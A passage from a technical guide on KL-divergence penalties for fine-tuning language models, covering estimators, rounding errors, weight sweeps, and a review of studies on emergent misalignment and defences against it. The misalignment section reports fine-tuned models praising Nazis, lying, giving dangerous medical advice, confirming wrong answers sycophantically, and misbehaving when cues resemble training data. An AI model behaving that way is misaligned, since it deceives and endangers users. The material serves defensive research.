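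Processing the positions in blocks avoids most of this memory use without changing the result. If the program computes the last layer and the KL for 256 positions at a time, each array takes about 156 MB. The program must also discard each block's logits and recompute them when it calculates the gradient, or it will still store the logits for every block.

### Keeping only the most likely tokens

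Zhang and Ba save memory by computing the KL exactly for only k tokens at each position. For forward KL, these are the k tokens most likely under the base model. This choice suits the penalty because a token that was likely under the base model stays in the set however rare it becomes in the fine-tuned model.

With k = 32, the base model's token IDs and log-probabilities take about 1 MB for a 4,096-token text. A developer could compute them once, then remove the base model from memory. For the 3.75 million tokens of replay text in the legal example, they would take about 1 GB, compared with 2.3 TB for the full vocabulary. The fine-tuned model still has to compute every logit, because the softmax divides by a sum over the whole vocabulary.

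The simplest way to handle the rest of the vocabulary, the tail, is to drop its terms from the sum, but this slightly suppresses the tail and can make the penalty negative. Suppose k is 2 in the four-token example, so the sum includes only A and B, with base probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30. This truncated sum is lowest when A has a probability of 0.667, B has 0.333, and C and D have none. Even before any fine-tuning, its gradient pushes C's logit down with a strength of 0.081. The effect is small when the top k tokens hold nearly all the probability, as they often do.

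Treating the tail as a single token removes this push. If R is the base model's total probability for the tail and R′ is the fine-tuned model's, the extra term is R · log(R/R′). The penalty is then a proper KL divergence over k + 1 outcomes, so it is never negative and has zero gradient when the models agree. But it constrains only the tail's total probability, so in the example, C and D could exchange probabilities without changing the penalty.

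Zhang and Ba estimate the tail instead, by drawing one token z from it in proportion to the base model's probabilities. For forward KL, the value of their estimator is the truncated sum plus R · log [ p0(z)/p(z) ], which equals the full KL on average. Its gradient works out as

−Σ (p0(j) − p(j)) · ∇log p(j) − R · [ 1 − p(z)/p0(z) ] · ∇log p(z)

where the sum covers the top k tokens and ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the weights. Averaged over z, this is the exact forward KL gradient for any k. When the models agree, every factor in front of a ∇ is zero, so drawing a random token adds no noise at the start of training.

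Sampling one random token per position still adds noise later on. In a synthetic test, Zhang and Ba found that the estimate with the sampled token beat the truncated sum only with enough samples. They suggest including the sampled token when k is small and considering the truncated sum alone when k is large.

### Estimating KL from the model's own samples

RL code often keeps only the probability of each token that the model wrote, so it has to estimate the KL from single tokens. Let w = p0/p be the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the sampled token. GRPO uses the estimator

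K3 = w − 1 − log w

The average of w over the fine-tuned model's samples is Σ p · (p0/p) = Σ p0 = 1, so w − 1 averages to zero. The average of −log w is Σ p · log(p/p0), which is reverse KL. K3 is therefore a correct estimate of reverse KL, and it is never negative, because log w never exceeds w − 1.

Its gradient is a different matter. GRPO adds K3 to the loss, and the software differentiates it while treating the sampled token as fixed. Since p0 is constant, the gradient of w is −w · ∇log p and the gradient of −log w is ∇log p. For one sample, this gives

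∇K3 = (1 − w) · ∇log p

Averaging over the model's samples gives

Σ p · (1 − p0/p) · ∇log p = Σ p · ∇log p − Σ p0 · ∇log p

The first sum is zero because it is the gradient of Σ p, which is always 1. The remaining term, −Σ p0 · ∇log p, is the gradient of forward KL. The training log therefore shows an estimate of reverse KL while the gradient updates the weights to reduce forward KL at each token. This mismatch arises because reverse KL also changes when the model's sampling probabilities change, and differentiating a fixed sample leaves out that effect.

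A GRPO run described as using a reverse KL penalty may have trained on a noisy forward KL gradient, which complicates the evidence on KL direction. This could be true of the runs by Chen and colleagues with a KL weight of 0.05 and of the reverse KL baseline in the DPH-RL experiments, if their code used the standard loss.

A developer who wants the logged value to match the gradient can record w · log w, which averages to forward KL. The derivation assumes that the samples come from the current model. If the program reuses samples for several updates, it must multiply each term by the token's current probability divided by its probability at the time of sampling.

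### Why sampling works badly for suppressed tokens

The average gradient is correct, but it comes mostly from tokens that the model almost never samples. In the next table, token B has a base probability of 0.30, and token A has gained whatever probability B lost. The pull is the upward push on B's logit, and the standard deviation is for a single sample.

| B's probability | Exact pull | w for B | Standard deviation of sampled pull | Chance of B in 1,000 samples |
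|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.5 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.29 | 30 | 2.9 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.30 | 3,000 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 0.000001 | 0.30 | 300,000 | 300 | 0.1% |

When B's probability is one in a million, the model has to sample from similar contexts about a million times before B is likely to appear. When it does appear, its gradient is about a million times the average pull. Most training code limits the size of each update, which prevents the damage such a gradient could do but also removes most of its benefit. If the program capped w at 10, for example, the average pull on B would fall from 0.30 to about 0.00001.

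When the samples don't include B, the updates lower A because it is too likely, but almost all the probability it loses goes to C and D. The sampled penalty then behaves more like reverse KL, restoring the balance among the tokens the model still uses while leaving B suppressed.

Summing over the vocabulary solves this problem, because B contributes its full 0.30 every time the model reaches the context. The top-k version also solves it, because B is one of the base model's likely tokens. Both versions still take their contexts from the fine-tuned model's answers, so if the model no longer begins answers in a certain way, the penalty does not cover what the base model would have written after that beginning.

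### What the estimators did in training runs

Zhang and Ba compared sampled and top-k penalties by training Qwen2.5-3B with RL to answer questions using a search engine. The table gives the average score over seven sets of questions.

| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.2 |
| Moving reference, K3 | 34.8 |
| Moving reference, top-k reverse KL | 36.4 |
| Moving reference, top-k forward KL | 42.3 |
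| Moving reference, top-k reverse KL with a term favouring the tail | 42.5 |

K3 and top-k forward KL have the same average gradient on the same contexts, so the gain from 34.8 to 42.3 is good evidence that the noise matters. With k = 32, leaving out the tail token lowered the score only to 42.2. Forward KL also kept the model's entropy higher than reverse KL did for most of training.

The results are weaker evidence about preserving a base model. The reference was a running average of the model in training, which worked better than a fixed reference but doesn't hold the model to its original behaviour. The tests also measured how well the model answered questions, not how closely it matched the base model.

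In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) studied both the choice of estimator and its place in the training code. A developer can add the estimate to the loss, as GRPO does, or subtract it from the reward, where the program treats it as a fixed number. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems with penalty weights of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The simpler estimator in the table, log(p/p0), also correctly estimates reverse KL.

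| Estimator | Place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(p/p0) | Reward | Reverse KL over whole answers | Stable |
| log(p/p0) | Loss | Zero | Unstable at some weights |
| K3 | Reward | Neither direction | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

With log(p/p0) in the loss, the penalty only adds noise. Putting K3 in the reward is worse because, for a single token, its average gradient is the reverse KL gradient minus the forward KL gradient, so training raises forward KL instead of lowering it. If the model samples a suppressed token, w and the penalty are both huge, so RL makes the token even rarer. This may help explain the collapse, which Shah and colleagues attribute to the bias and high variance of the gradient.

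Of the two stable options, putting log(p/p0) in the reward consistently gave better results than putting K3 in the loss. At a weight of 0.05, Qwen scored 64.0 per cent on MATH500 with the first and 61.3 with the second. On college physics, which was not part of the training, it scored 50.8 and 42.9. For Llama, the difference was larger in mathematics (48.1 against 41.9) than on the science tests. The first option also did better for Qwen when the training samples were up to ten updates old. Those runs were unstable without a KL term, and both options prevented this.

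Shah and colleagues recommend using estimators with the correct reverse KL gradient by default. Their comparison doesn't show whether forward or reverse KL is better, because the forward penalty was the noisy sampled version and acted on single tokens, while the reverse penalty covered whole answers. The science scores mostly rose during training, so the tests provide little evidence about forgetting.

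Their advice also conflicts with that of Zhang and Ba, who found that whole-answer penalties did not help in reasoning and search tasks. They recommend penalizing each token in the loss. In their search experiment, WARP, an existing method with a whole-answer penalty, scored only 10.6 per cent. But WARP is a complete method, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. A more informative test would compare log(p/p0) in the reward with a top-k penalty in the loss, using the same task and the same fixed reference.

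### Rounding errors near zero

Fine-tuning starts with two identical models, so the penalty starts at zero and stays small for some time. Rounding errors matter most in this range. If the probabilities differ by a small relative amount d, the KL is on the order of d², but the usual formula computes it by adding positive and negative terms on the order of d. The terms nearly cancel, but their rounding errors remain. These errors are around 0.00000006 in FP32, the standard 32-bit format, and 0.0005 in the 16-bit format FP16. When B's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.29 and A gains the difference, the forward KL is only 0.00025 nats, so FP16 can't measure it reliably.

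Yang and colleagues tested PyTorch's KL formulas for common distributions, such as the normal and the exponential, against references of certified accuracy. The table shows the share of results with an error of at least 1 per cent.

| True KL (nats) | FP32 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 0.1% | 22.7% |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 2.4% | 86.8% |
| 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 23.7% | 99.3% |
| 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 86.4% | Too small to score |

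At still smaller divergences, nearly 30 per cent of the FP32 results were negative, which is impossible for a true KL. `F.kl_div` was also inaccurate when given FP32 probabilities as the target. Between 35 and 70 per cent of its sums were off by at least 1 per cent, on test data that deliberately included many tiny divergences. Using log-probabilities as the target made the function itself much more accurate, but did not remove the rounding errors already in its inputs.

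For language models, FP32 is usually enough to measure the KL. Yang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a published version whose weights are compressed to 8 bits. The true average KL between the two was 0.00045 nats. In FP16, `F.kl_div` underestimated this average by 19 per cent and gave negative values for 30 per cent of the tokens, and with the default `"mean"` setting it returned exactly zero. In FP32, the average was correct to within 0.1 per cent. The pseudocode therefore converts the logits to FP32 before the softmax.

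PyTorch users who report negative KL values are often told to set them to zero. This hides the symptom and removes the gradient at those tokens. It also makes the average too high, because the positive errors remain.

### A copy that drifts from its original

Rounding errors in the gradient can also change a model that should stay the same. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues made an exact copy of a small network and trained the copy for 300 steps with forward KL to the original as the only loss. The correct gradient is zero throughout, but with PyTorch's standard losses the copy changed in all 2,160 runs. The table shows how often the copy's most likely token differed from the original's after training, for a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. BF16 is a 16-bit format with a wider range than FP16 but less precision.

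| Optimiser and learning rate | FP32 | FP16 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, 0.0001 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 1.5% |
| Adam, 0.001 | 6.4% | 36.7% | 7.5% |
| Adam, 0.01 | 47.2% | 97.4% | 46.1% |
| Plain gradient descent, 0.01 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. If the only gradient is rounding error, Adam enlarges it into a full-sized step, while plain gradient descent leaves it tiny. In FP32, this rounding error gave a gradient of only about 0.00000005 at the start.

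Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, trace the error to how standard code computes the gradient on each logit, p − p0. The code computes the two probabilities separately, by slightly different sequences of operations, and then subtracts them, so they may differ in the last digit even when the logits are identical. In one example with three tokens and logit differences of about 0.0000001, the standard gradient was nearly three times too small for one token and had the wrong sign for another. Replacing `F.kl_div` alone doesn't help, because the subtraction happens in the gradient of the log-softmax. Yang and colleagues confirmed that a perfectly accurate replacement left the training runs bit-for-bit unchanged.

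Both groups fix the problem by subtracting the logits first. In the version by Yang and colleagues, the program computes u = log(p0/p) for each token directly from the differences between the two models' logits. It then uses

forward KL = Σ p · [ u · exp(u) − (exp(u) − 1) ]

gradient on a token's logit = −p · (exp(u) − 1)

with a library function that computes exp(u) − 1 accurately when u is small. The formula is the same as the usual one, because the added terms sum to zero over the vocabulary, but now no term can be negative. When the logits are equal, the penalty and its gradient are exactly zero. With this loss, the copied network did not move in any of 720 runs.

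On one type of GPU, the repaired loss took 3 to 10 times as long as the standard calculation for FP32 logits and up to 22 times as long for 16-bit ones. For 512 positions with the full Qwen vocabulary in BF16, it took 72 milliseconds instead of 3.2. *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) also found that the repaired softmax by Barron and colleagues could give undefined gradients where PyTorch's version did not. This happened only for logits around 10³⁰⁸, far larger than a working language model produces.

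Most developers probably don't need the repair. Yang and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a task loss plus a KL penalty towards the base model, which is much closer to ordinary fine-tuning. The standard and repaired losses differed by less than the variation between random seeds, and the repair had no measurable effect even with penalty weights of 10, 100 and 1,000. A likely reason is that the task loss supplies real gradients, so Adam doesn't enlarge the rounding errors. The repair is more useful when KL is the only loss, or when some weights receive no gradient from the task.

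### A check before the first update

The developer should compute the penalty once before training and confirm that it is close to zero. In FP32, if both models process the text in the same way, a value around 0.0000001, positive or negative, is only rounding error. A larger value may mean that dropout is on or that the two passes use different software settings. Yang and colleagues ran identical Qwen weights in BF16 with two batch sizes and measured a KL of 0.0011 nats between the outputs. Changing the implementation of attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another, raised the KL to 0.039 nats, and the most likely token differed at 8 per cent of positions. Developers who store the base model's probabilities in advance should therefore compute them with the same code and precision they use in training.

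The penalty should rise above zero after a few updates. If it stays at exactly zero while the task loss falls, the program has probably left the adapter on during the base model's pass and is comparing the fine-tuned model with itself.

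## Keeping narrow training from changing general behaviour

Fine-tuning on one subject can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered a serious case of this, emergent misalignment, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws the user had not asked for. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in contexts unrelated to code, the model praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect by training reasoning models with RL (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2026).

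Harmless training data can also change a model's general behaviour. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed one and asked whether it was right. The proposed answers were always correct, so the assistant always agreed. Training made the model better at these problems and at modular arithmetic, which wasn't in the data. But the model also became sycophantic, meaning that it confirmed wrong answers, most often in mathematics but also on capital cities and medicine. The researchers counted only cases where the model gave the correct answer when asked directly, so ignorance doesn't explain the result.

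In both cases, more than one rule fits the training data. "Agree with the user" fits the mathematics examples as well as "agree when the user is right", and "be malicious" fits the insecure code as well as "write insecure code". It is less clear why models so often learn the broader rule. Wang and colleagues trace emergent misalignment to internal features that represent a persona, which suggests that training strengthens a malicious character the model could already imitate. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues instead that the effect is ordinary generalisation from the data. It reports that how harmful a model's answers were depended strongly on how close the prompts were to the training data in the model's internal representations. If so, prompts close to the training subject need the most protection.

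### Why a penalty on other prompts might help

The task loss measures only how well the model predicts the training answers, so it can't distinguish a broad change from a narrow one that fits those answers equally well. Adding a KL penalty on unrelated prompts favours the narrow change, because the broad one shifts the model's predictions on those prompts more. For example, suppose a model could fit harmful medical answers by becoming harmful either on all questions or only on medical ones. Suppose also that the narrow solution has a task loss 0.02 nats higher, because the model must learn to limit the harmful behaviour to medical questions. If the broad solution has an average KL of 0.05 nats on general prompts and the narrow one has none, the narrow solution has the lower penalised loss once the penalty weight λ exceeds 0.4.

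Some evidence supports the assumption that the narrow solution fits the training data slightly worse. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Turner and colleagues in which a KL penalty kept misalignment narrow. The resulting model had a higher training loss than the broadly misaligned one, and a little further training without the penalty made it broadly misaligned. A developer who continues training on the same data therefore has to keep the penalty on.

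Reverse KL is the more obvious choice for this purpose, because emergent misalignment consists largely of new behaviour, which forward KL penalises only lightly. In the earlier example of an insult whose probability rose from one in a million to one in twenty, forward KL would need about ten times the weight of reverse KL to penalise the change equally.

### A penalty on 300 general examples

Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to confine the harm to medical questions. They wanted to test whether a method could teach a model one behaviour without that behaviour spreading, and harmful advice is easy to measure. To protect the model's other behaviour, they used a proxy dataset of about 300 helpful, honest and harmless answers. They deliberately kept it small because a developer can never cover every situation in which a model might misbehave.

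They compared seven methods.

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Mixing | Adds the proxy examples to the training data, sometimes with extra weight |
| KL penalty | Keeps the model's predictions on the proxy examples close to the base model's |
| Representation constraint | Keeps the model's internal activations on the proxy examples close to the base model's |
| Gradient projection | Removes the part of each task gradient that lies along the proxy gradient |
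| DPO | Trains on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers alongside the task |
| Safe LoRA | Projects the adapter's weights onto a direction associated with safety training |
| O-LoRA | Learns the task and the proxy data in separate sets of weight directions |

GPT-4.1-nano scored the answers from 0 to 100. The researchers counted any answer below 80 as misaligned, because the original model's answers never scored lower. They measured learning by the rate of misaligned answers to medical questions, and protection by the rate of aligned answers to general questions.

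With every method, there was a trade-off between preserving general alignment and learning the medical behaviour, but the KL penalty and DPO gave the best combinations of the two. Simply mixing in the proxy data slightly lowered general alignment. Giving the proxy examples more weight raised general alignment, but the model then learned less of the medical behaviour. Training for longer with the KL penalty improved its results further. Repeated runs of each method gave similar results.

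The paper's appendix gives the formula as KL(p || p0), which is reverse KL. The experiment therefore supports KL penalties in general, not forward KL in particular.

### Why the penalty beat mixing

Because the model had not written the proxy answers, next-token loss and a KL penalty had different targets on them. With only about 300 answers, mixing them into the training data could teach the model their wording and style without making it more careful elsewhere, whereas the penalty only held the model to its original predictions.

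One of the researchers gave much the same explanation in a comment on the work, and added that some of the answers were not very good. The answers came from a preference dataset, where the preferred answer only has to be better than the rejected one. This would harm mixing more than the KL penalty, because the penalty doesn't treat the answers as correct. In a separate run, mixing in a more varied safety dataset worked better. The researcher suggested repeating the comparison with answers sampled from the base model. The gap should shrink, because next-token training on the base model's own samples has the same average gradient as forward KL.

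### Where gradient projection did better

In the sycophancy experiment, the proxy examples showed an assistant correcting users who were wrong about capital cities. Gradient projection gave the best combination of mathematical skill and resistance to sycophancy. The KL penalty and the representation constraint also did well.

If g is the gradient of the task loss and a is the gradient of the loss on the proxy data, gradient projection replaces g with

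g − [ (g · a) / (a · a) ] · a

The result is at right angles to a, so a small task update by plain gradient descent leaves the proxy loss almost unchanged. This may be an advantage at the start of training, when a KL penalty still has zero gradient. However, gradient projection has no strength setting for adjusting the balance between learning and protection.

The ranking is uncertain because the 95 per cent confidence intervals were wide, even with six runs per method. The results of ordinary fine-tuning varied just as much. The medical experiment is better evidence for the KL penalty because its results were more consistent.

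Safe LoRA did poorly in both experiments. It takes its safety direction from the difference between the chat model's weights and the pretrained model's. Azarbal and colleagues suggest that this direction represents refusal well but not resistance to sycophancy, since chat training probably makes models more sycophantic.

### Which topics the proxy data protected

Proxy data mainly protected behaviour on related topics. In the mathematics experiment, correcting wrong answers about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on such problems, but corrections about more distant subjects did not.

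Azarbal and colleagues studied this further with an artificial task. They taught a Gemma model to name a colour based on a point's position and a trigger word from one of seven categories, such as foods, animals or positive emotions. After the model had learned the rule perfectly, they trained it to reverse the colours for words about positive emotions, and its accuracy on every other category fell to zero.

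Adding examples with a single food word to this training led the model to give the right colours for that word but for few others. With five words from one category, accuracy rose throughout that category and sometimes in others. Words about negative emotions were the hardest to protect, probably because they are the most similar to the words whose rule had changed. Random strings of letters and digits were the easiest, and adding a single string restored much of the accuracy on the other strings. These results come from mixing extra examples into training rather than from a KL penalty, which might generalise differently.

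*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned four models on acceptable answers from a research setting and found that they behaved worse in a setting where privacy mattered. Mixing in general safety examples did not reliably help, even when they outnumbered the research examples four to one. This is a reason to apply a KL penalty on prompts from subjects close to the new task as well as on general ones.

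### A penalty on the harmful data itself

Kaczér and colleagues looked for defences suited to companies that let customers fine-tune models through an API. These companies may not know what a customer's data will teach the model, so a defence must prevent broad harm without interfering with ordinary training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 5,400 examples per run, on four harmful datasets: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice.

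They computed the KL penalty on those same examples. They don't specify the direction of the divergence between the two models, so their results, too, are evidence for KL penalties in general.

GPT-4o-mini judged the models' answers to 24 general questions. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. The models also answered unseen questions from the training domain, where a high rate of harmful answers meant that the model had learned the behaviour in the training data. The table shows averages over the four datasets for the 7-billion-parameter model.

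| Penalty weight λ | Misaligned answers to general questions (%) | Misaligned answers in the trained domain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 18.8 | 35.7 |
| 0.01 | 14.9 | 36.2 |
| 0.03 | 10.7 | 34.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 19.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 2.3 |

On average, the penalty at λ = 0.1 removed over 90 per cent of the general misalignment but also nearly half of the learning in the trained domain. At λ = 1, the model learned almost nothing, and its score in the trained domain stayed close to the original model's 1.3 per cent. Results were better on insecure code, where λ = 0.03 reduced general misalignment from 4.0 to 0.5 per cent but lowered the rate in the trained domain only from 51.6 to 50.2 per cent.

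In this setting, preventing the model from learning the trained behaviour is arguably harmless, because the behaviour is bad. Kaczér and colleagues therefore also tested benign tasks. One of these, OpSwap, is arithmetic with changed symbols, such as a plus sign that means multiplication. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved between 30 and 38 per cent of problems at the three levels with changed symbols. With the penalty at λ = 0.1, it solved 0, 1 and 0 per cent, the same as before training.

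They conclude that KL penalties hinder tasks that differ greatly from the base model's usual behaviour. But under forward KL at this weight, the ceiling on the target's probability would be at least 0.91, which is too high to explain a complete failure. The run may have been too short, with only one pass through the data, or the penalty may have been reverse KL, which holds down very unlikely targets more strongly.

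The penalty did not lower the score on a more realistic task, answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model scored zero, ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 41.6 per cent, and fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 44.6 per cent. The answers are extracts from the passages, so the model may have had to contradict its own predictions less often than in OpSwap.

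In a small RL experiment on school mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct improved from 66 to 91 per cent without a penalty, and to 88 per cent with a KL weight of 0.1. At a weight of 1, it fell to 61 per cent.

### Other defences

Kaczér and colleagues compared the KL penalty with several alternatives.

Interleaving adds safe examples to the training data, in this case harmless requests and good answers from a public dataset called WildGuardMix. In the improved version, the researchers compare each example's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) under an aligned model with its perplexity under models already misaligned by other datasets. They keep the examples with the largest gap and remove refusals. They estimate that this selection would take about 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with 80 for the hundred fine-tuning runs that could use the selected examples.

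The persona vector method adds a vector associated with evil behaviour to the model's internal activations during training, so the weights don't have to change as much to produce harmful answers. The developer removes the vector after training.

Inoculation prompting has a similar purpose but works by adding an instruction to the training prompts, such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant." The model can then learn to associate the bad answers in the training data with that instruction, which is absent in normal use.

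The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model, in percentages. The first three columns are averages over the four harmful datasets, and the OpSwap column is an average over the three levels with changed symbols.

| Training | General misalignment | Incoherent general answers | Misalignment in trained domain | OpSwap | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 41.6 |
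| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 | 0.3 | 44.6 |
| 5% safe examples | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
| 5% safe examples, chosen by perplexity gap | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 | 35.7 | 40.3 |
| Persona vectors | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 | 35.3 | 48.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 | 35.6 | 43.0 |

Kaczér and colleagues consider interleaving with selected examples the best method overall, because it prevented most of the misalignment without making anything harder to learn. The KL penalty's clearest advantage was coherence. Persona vectors also worked well in supervised training, but in the RL experiment they kept the model from improving, and accuracy fell to 38 per cent at the higher strength.

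Most of these figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little. Two runs on legal advice with the same KL penalty settings gave general misalignment of 2.2 and 3.0 per cent. The ranking of the methods also changed with model size. In the 32-billion-parameter model, general misalignment averaged 30.3 per cent without a defence, 2.8 per cent with the KL penalty, and 4.5 per cent with either selected examples or inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting worked much better at this size.

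### Why the two studies may disagree

Azarbal and colleagues found that a KL penalty made better use of safe examples than mixing them into the training data did. Kaczér and colleagues recommend mixing and warn that the KL penalty obstructs learning. The choice of text on which the penalty is computed could explain much of this difference, but neither group tested this.

Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty on the fine-tuning examples, where every step towards the training answers increased the penalty. Azarbal and colleagues computed theirs on general examples, where the model had nothing new to learn. A penalty on separate text would probably not have stopped the model from learning OpSwap, because it would not have covered the arithmetic problems.

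Another experiment by Kaczér and colleagues supports this explanation. They interleaved the fine-tuning data with safe answers that the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had written itself. If they sampled those answers at temperature 1, training on them had the same average gradient as a forward KL penalty on the same text, so this is the closest either study came to testing such a penalty. With 5 per cent of these examples, the model's general misalignment fell from 18.8 to 2.4 per cent, while its misalignment in the trained domain was 37.2 per cent, slightly above the figure with no defence. The model therefore kept most of its general behaviour without learning less of the task.

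Mixing probably failed in one study and worked in the other because the safe examples differed in quality. The WildGuardMix examples covered a wide range of requests, whereas some of the answers in the other set were poor. The number of examples doesn't explain the difference, because Kaczér and colleagues used 270 (5 per cent of 5,400), about as many as Azarbal and colleagues. The two studies also used different models and different thresholds for misalignment, so an answer that scored 60 would count as misaligned for Azarbal and colleagues but not for Kaczér and colleagues.

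A direct test would repeat the experiments by Kaczér and colleagues with the KL penalty on the WildGuardMix prompts, once using forward KL and once using reverse KL. It should include OpSwap because the penalty did worst there.

### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

A defence may appear to work only because the test questions don't resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent good conversations. On the usual general questions, fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate rose to 22.3 per cent. Training on as many as 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code did not solve the problem either.

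The cue that triggers misalignment can be a subject instead of a format. Another GPT-4o model was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness, because system prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt could trigger misalignment even when they were harmless or meant the opposite.

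Dubiński and colleagues did not test KL penalties, but a penalty on general prompts could easily have the same problem. The penalty trains the model to behave normally on text like the penalty text, and the task loss trains it to behave badly on text like the training data. Neither determines how the model responds to a borderline prompt, such as a question about fishing. Developers can include such prompts in the penalty text, as long as they want the model to keep its old answers to them.

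## Setting the weight and checking the result

The penalty text determines which behaviour the penalty can protect, and the weight λ determines how strongly. The floors and ceilings derived earlier are only a rough guide to the effect of a given weight in a real model, so the developer has to find λ by trial.

### Sweeping the weight

Useful weights can differ by a factor of a thousand, so it makes sense to space the trial values by ratio, each about three times the last. For a penalty on separate text, a first sweep might use 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10 and 30. For a penalty on the fine-tuning examples themselves, a range from 0.003 to 1 is more sensible, because a strong penalty there blocks learning. All other settings should stay the same from run to run.

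The developer then plots each run with new-task performance on the horizontal axis and retained behaviour on the vertical axis. The run with λ = 0 is ordinary fine-tuning, and runs with larger λ fall closer to the base model. It helps to decide beforehand how much new-task performance to give up, say one point, and then pick the run within that limit that retains the most behaviour.

Adding the two scores is a poor substitute for this decision. Scholz and colleagues chose settings for their 1-billion-parameter translation models by the highest sum of COMET and the general benchmark average. By the same rule, their larger Spanish model should not be fine-tuned at all, because the original model's scores add up to 152.8, while even elastic weight consolidation, the best method on general benchmarks, reaches only 152.1.

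The curve also needs a comparison with ways of limiting drift that use less compute, such as stopping earlier. In one experiment in *Ambient LLMs* (Daras, Papachristou and colleagues, 2026), plain SFT on 215,000 instruction examples raised the instruction-following score from 71.0 after two epochs to 80.8 after six, while the competition mathematics score fell from 37.3 to 30.0 and scores on six other benchmarks fell too. A penalised run that scores 71 on instruction following should therefore be compared with the two-epoch run. Scholz and colleagues plotted all their runs together, including 40 for Amharic alone, and found that for almost every KL setting, some setting of elastic weight consolidation was better on both axes.

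Picking the best of many runs favours those that scored well by chance, so the developer should repeat the chosen setting with two or three random seeds and report results on test questions not used to choose it.

### Why a weight does not carry over

In the translation study, the best KL weight for the 1-billion-parameter model was 0.0025 for Amharic and 0.03 for Arabic. The method was the same for both languages, but the model had to learn much more for Amharic, where plain SFT raised COMET by 25.9 points, compared with 8.5 for Arabic.

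The formula itself often differs between papers. If two programs both average the task loss, but one averages the KL over the tokens of a 500-token answer and the other sums it, a weight of 0.01 in the second has the same effect as a weight of 5 in the first. The scale of the task loss also matters. In RL, if rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2, dividing by it multiplies them by five and makes the same λ five times weaker.

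Some training programs have no explicit λ. Daras and colleagues randomly use the SFT loss on three quarters of the steps and the penalty on the rest. On average, this is equivalent to λ = 0.25/0.75 = 1/3.

The choice of text can matter even more than these details. Marek and colleagues used a weight of 10 on separate replay text, which would be far too strong on the fine-tuning examples. A published λ is therefore useful only with the full loss and a description of the text. The KL at the end of training, in nats per token on a stated text, is easier to compare than λ.

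### Letting a controller set the weight

With a fixed weight, the final KL depends on the task. An adaptive controller instead aims for a chosen KL and changes the weight to reach it. Ziegler and colleagues used one with the reverse KL penalty in their GPT-2 experiments:

error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new λ = λ × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target is 0.020 nats and the measured KL is 0.022, the error is 0.1 and λ rises by 1 per cent. Because the error is limited, λ can change by at most 2 per cent per update, so doubling it takes about 35 updates. The same rule works for forward KL on penalty text.

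At the start of training, the KL is zero, so the controller lowers λ by 2 per cent at every update. At this rate, 13 per cent of the initial weight would remain after 100 updates. The developer can avoid this by keeping λ fixed until the KL first reaches the target. The controller also weakens the penalty whenever the KL is below the target, which lets the model drift even when the task doesn't require it. A controller that can raise λ but never lower it below its starting value is safer when the purpose is to protect likely tokens.

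The target still needs its own sweep. A fixed weight is simpler for a single project because the loss function stays the same throughout training. A controller is more useful to a team that fine-tunes the same model on many datasets with the same penalty text.

### How well KL predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues claim that forward KL, averaged over prompts from the new task, shows how much a model has forgotten. They call this relationship the "empirical forgetting law." Developers can measure this KL without any old data.

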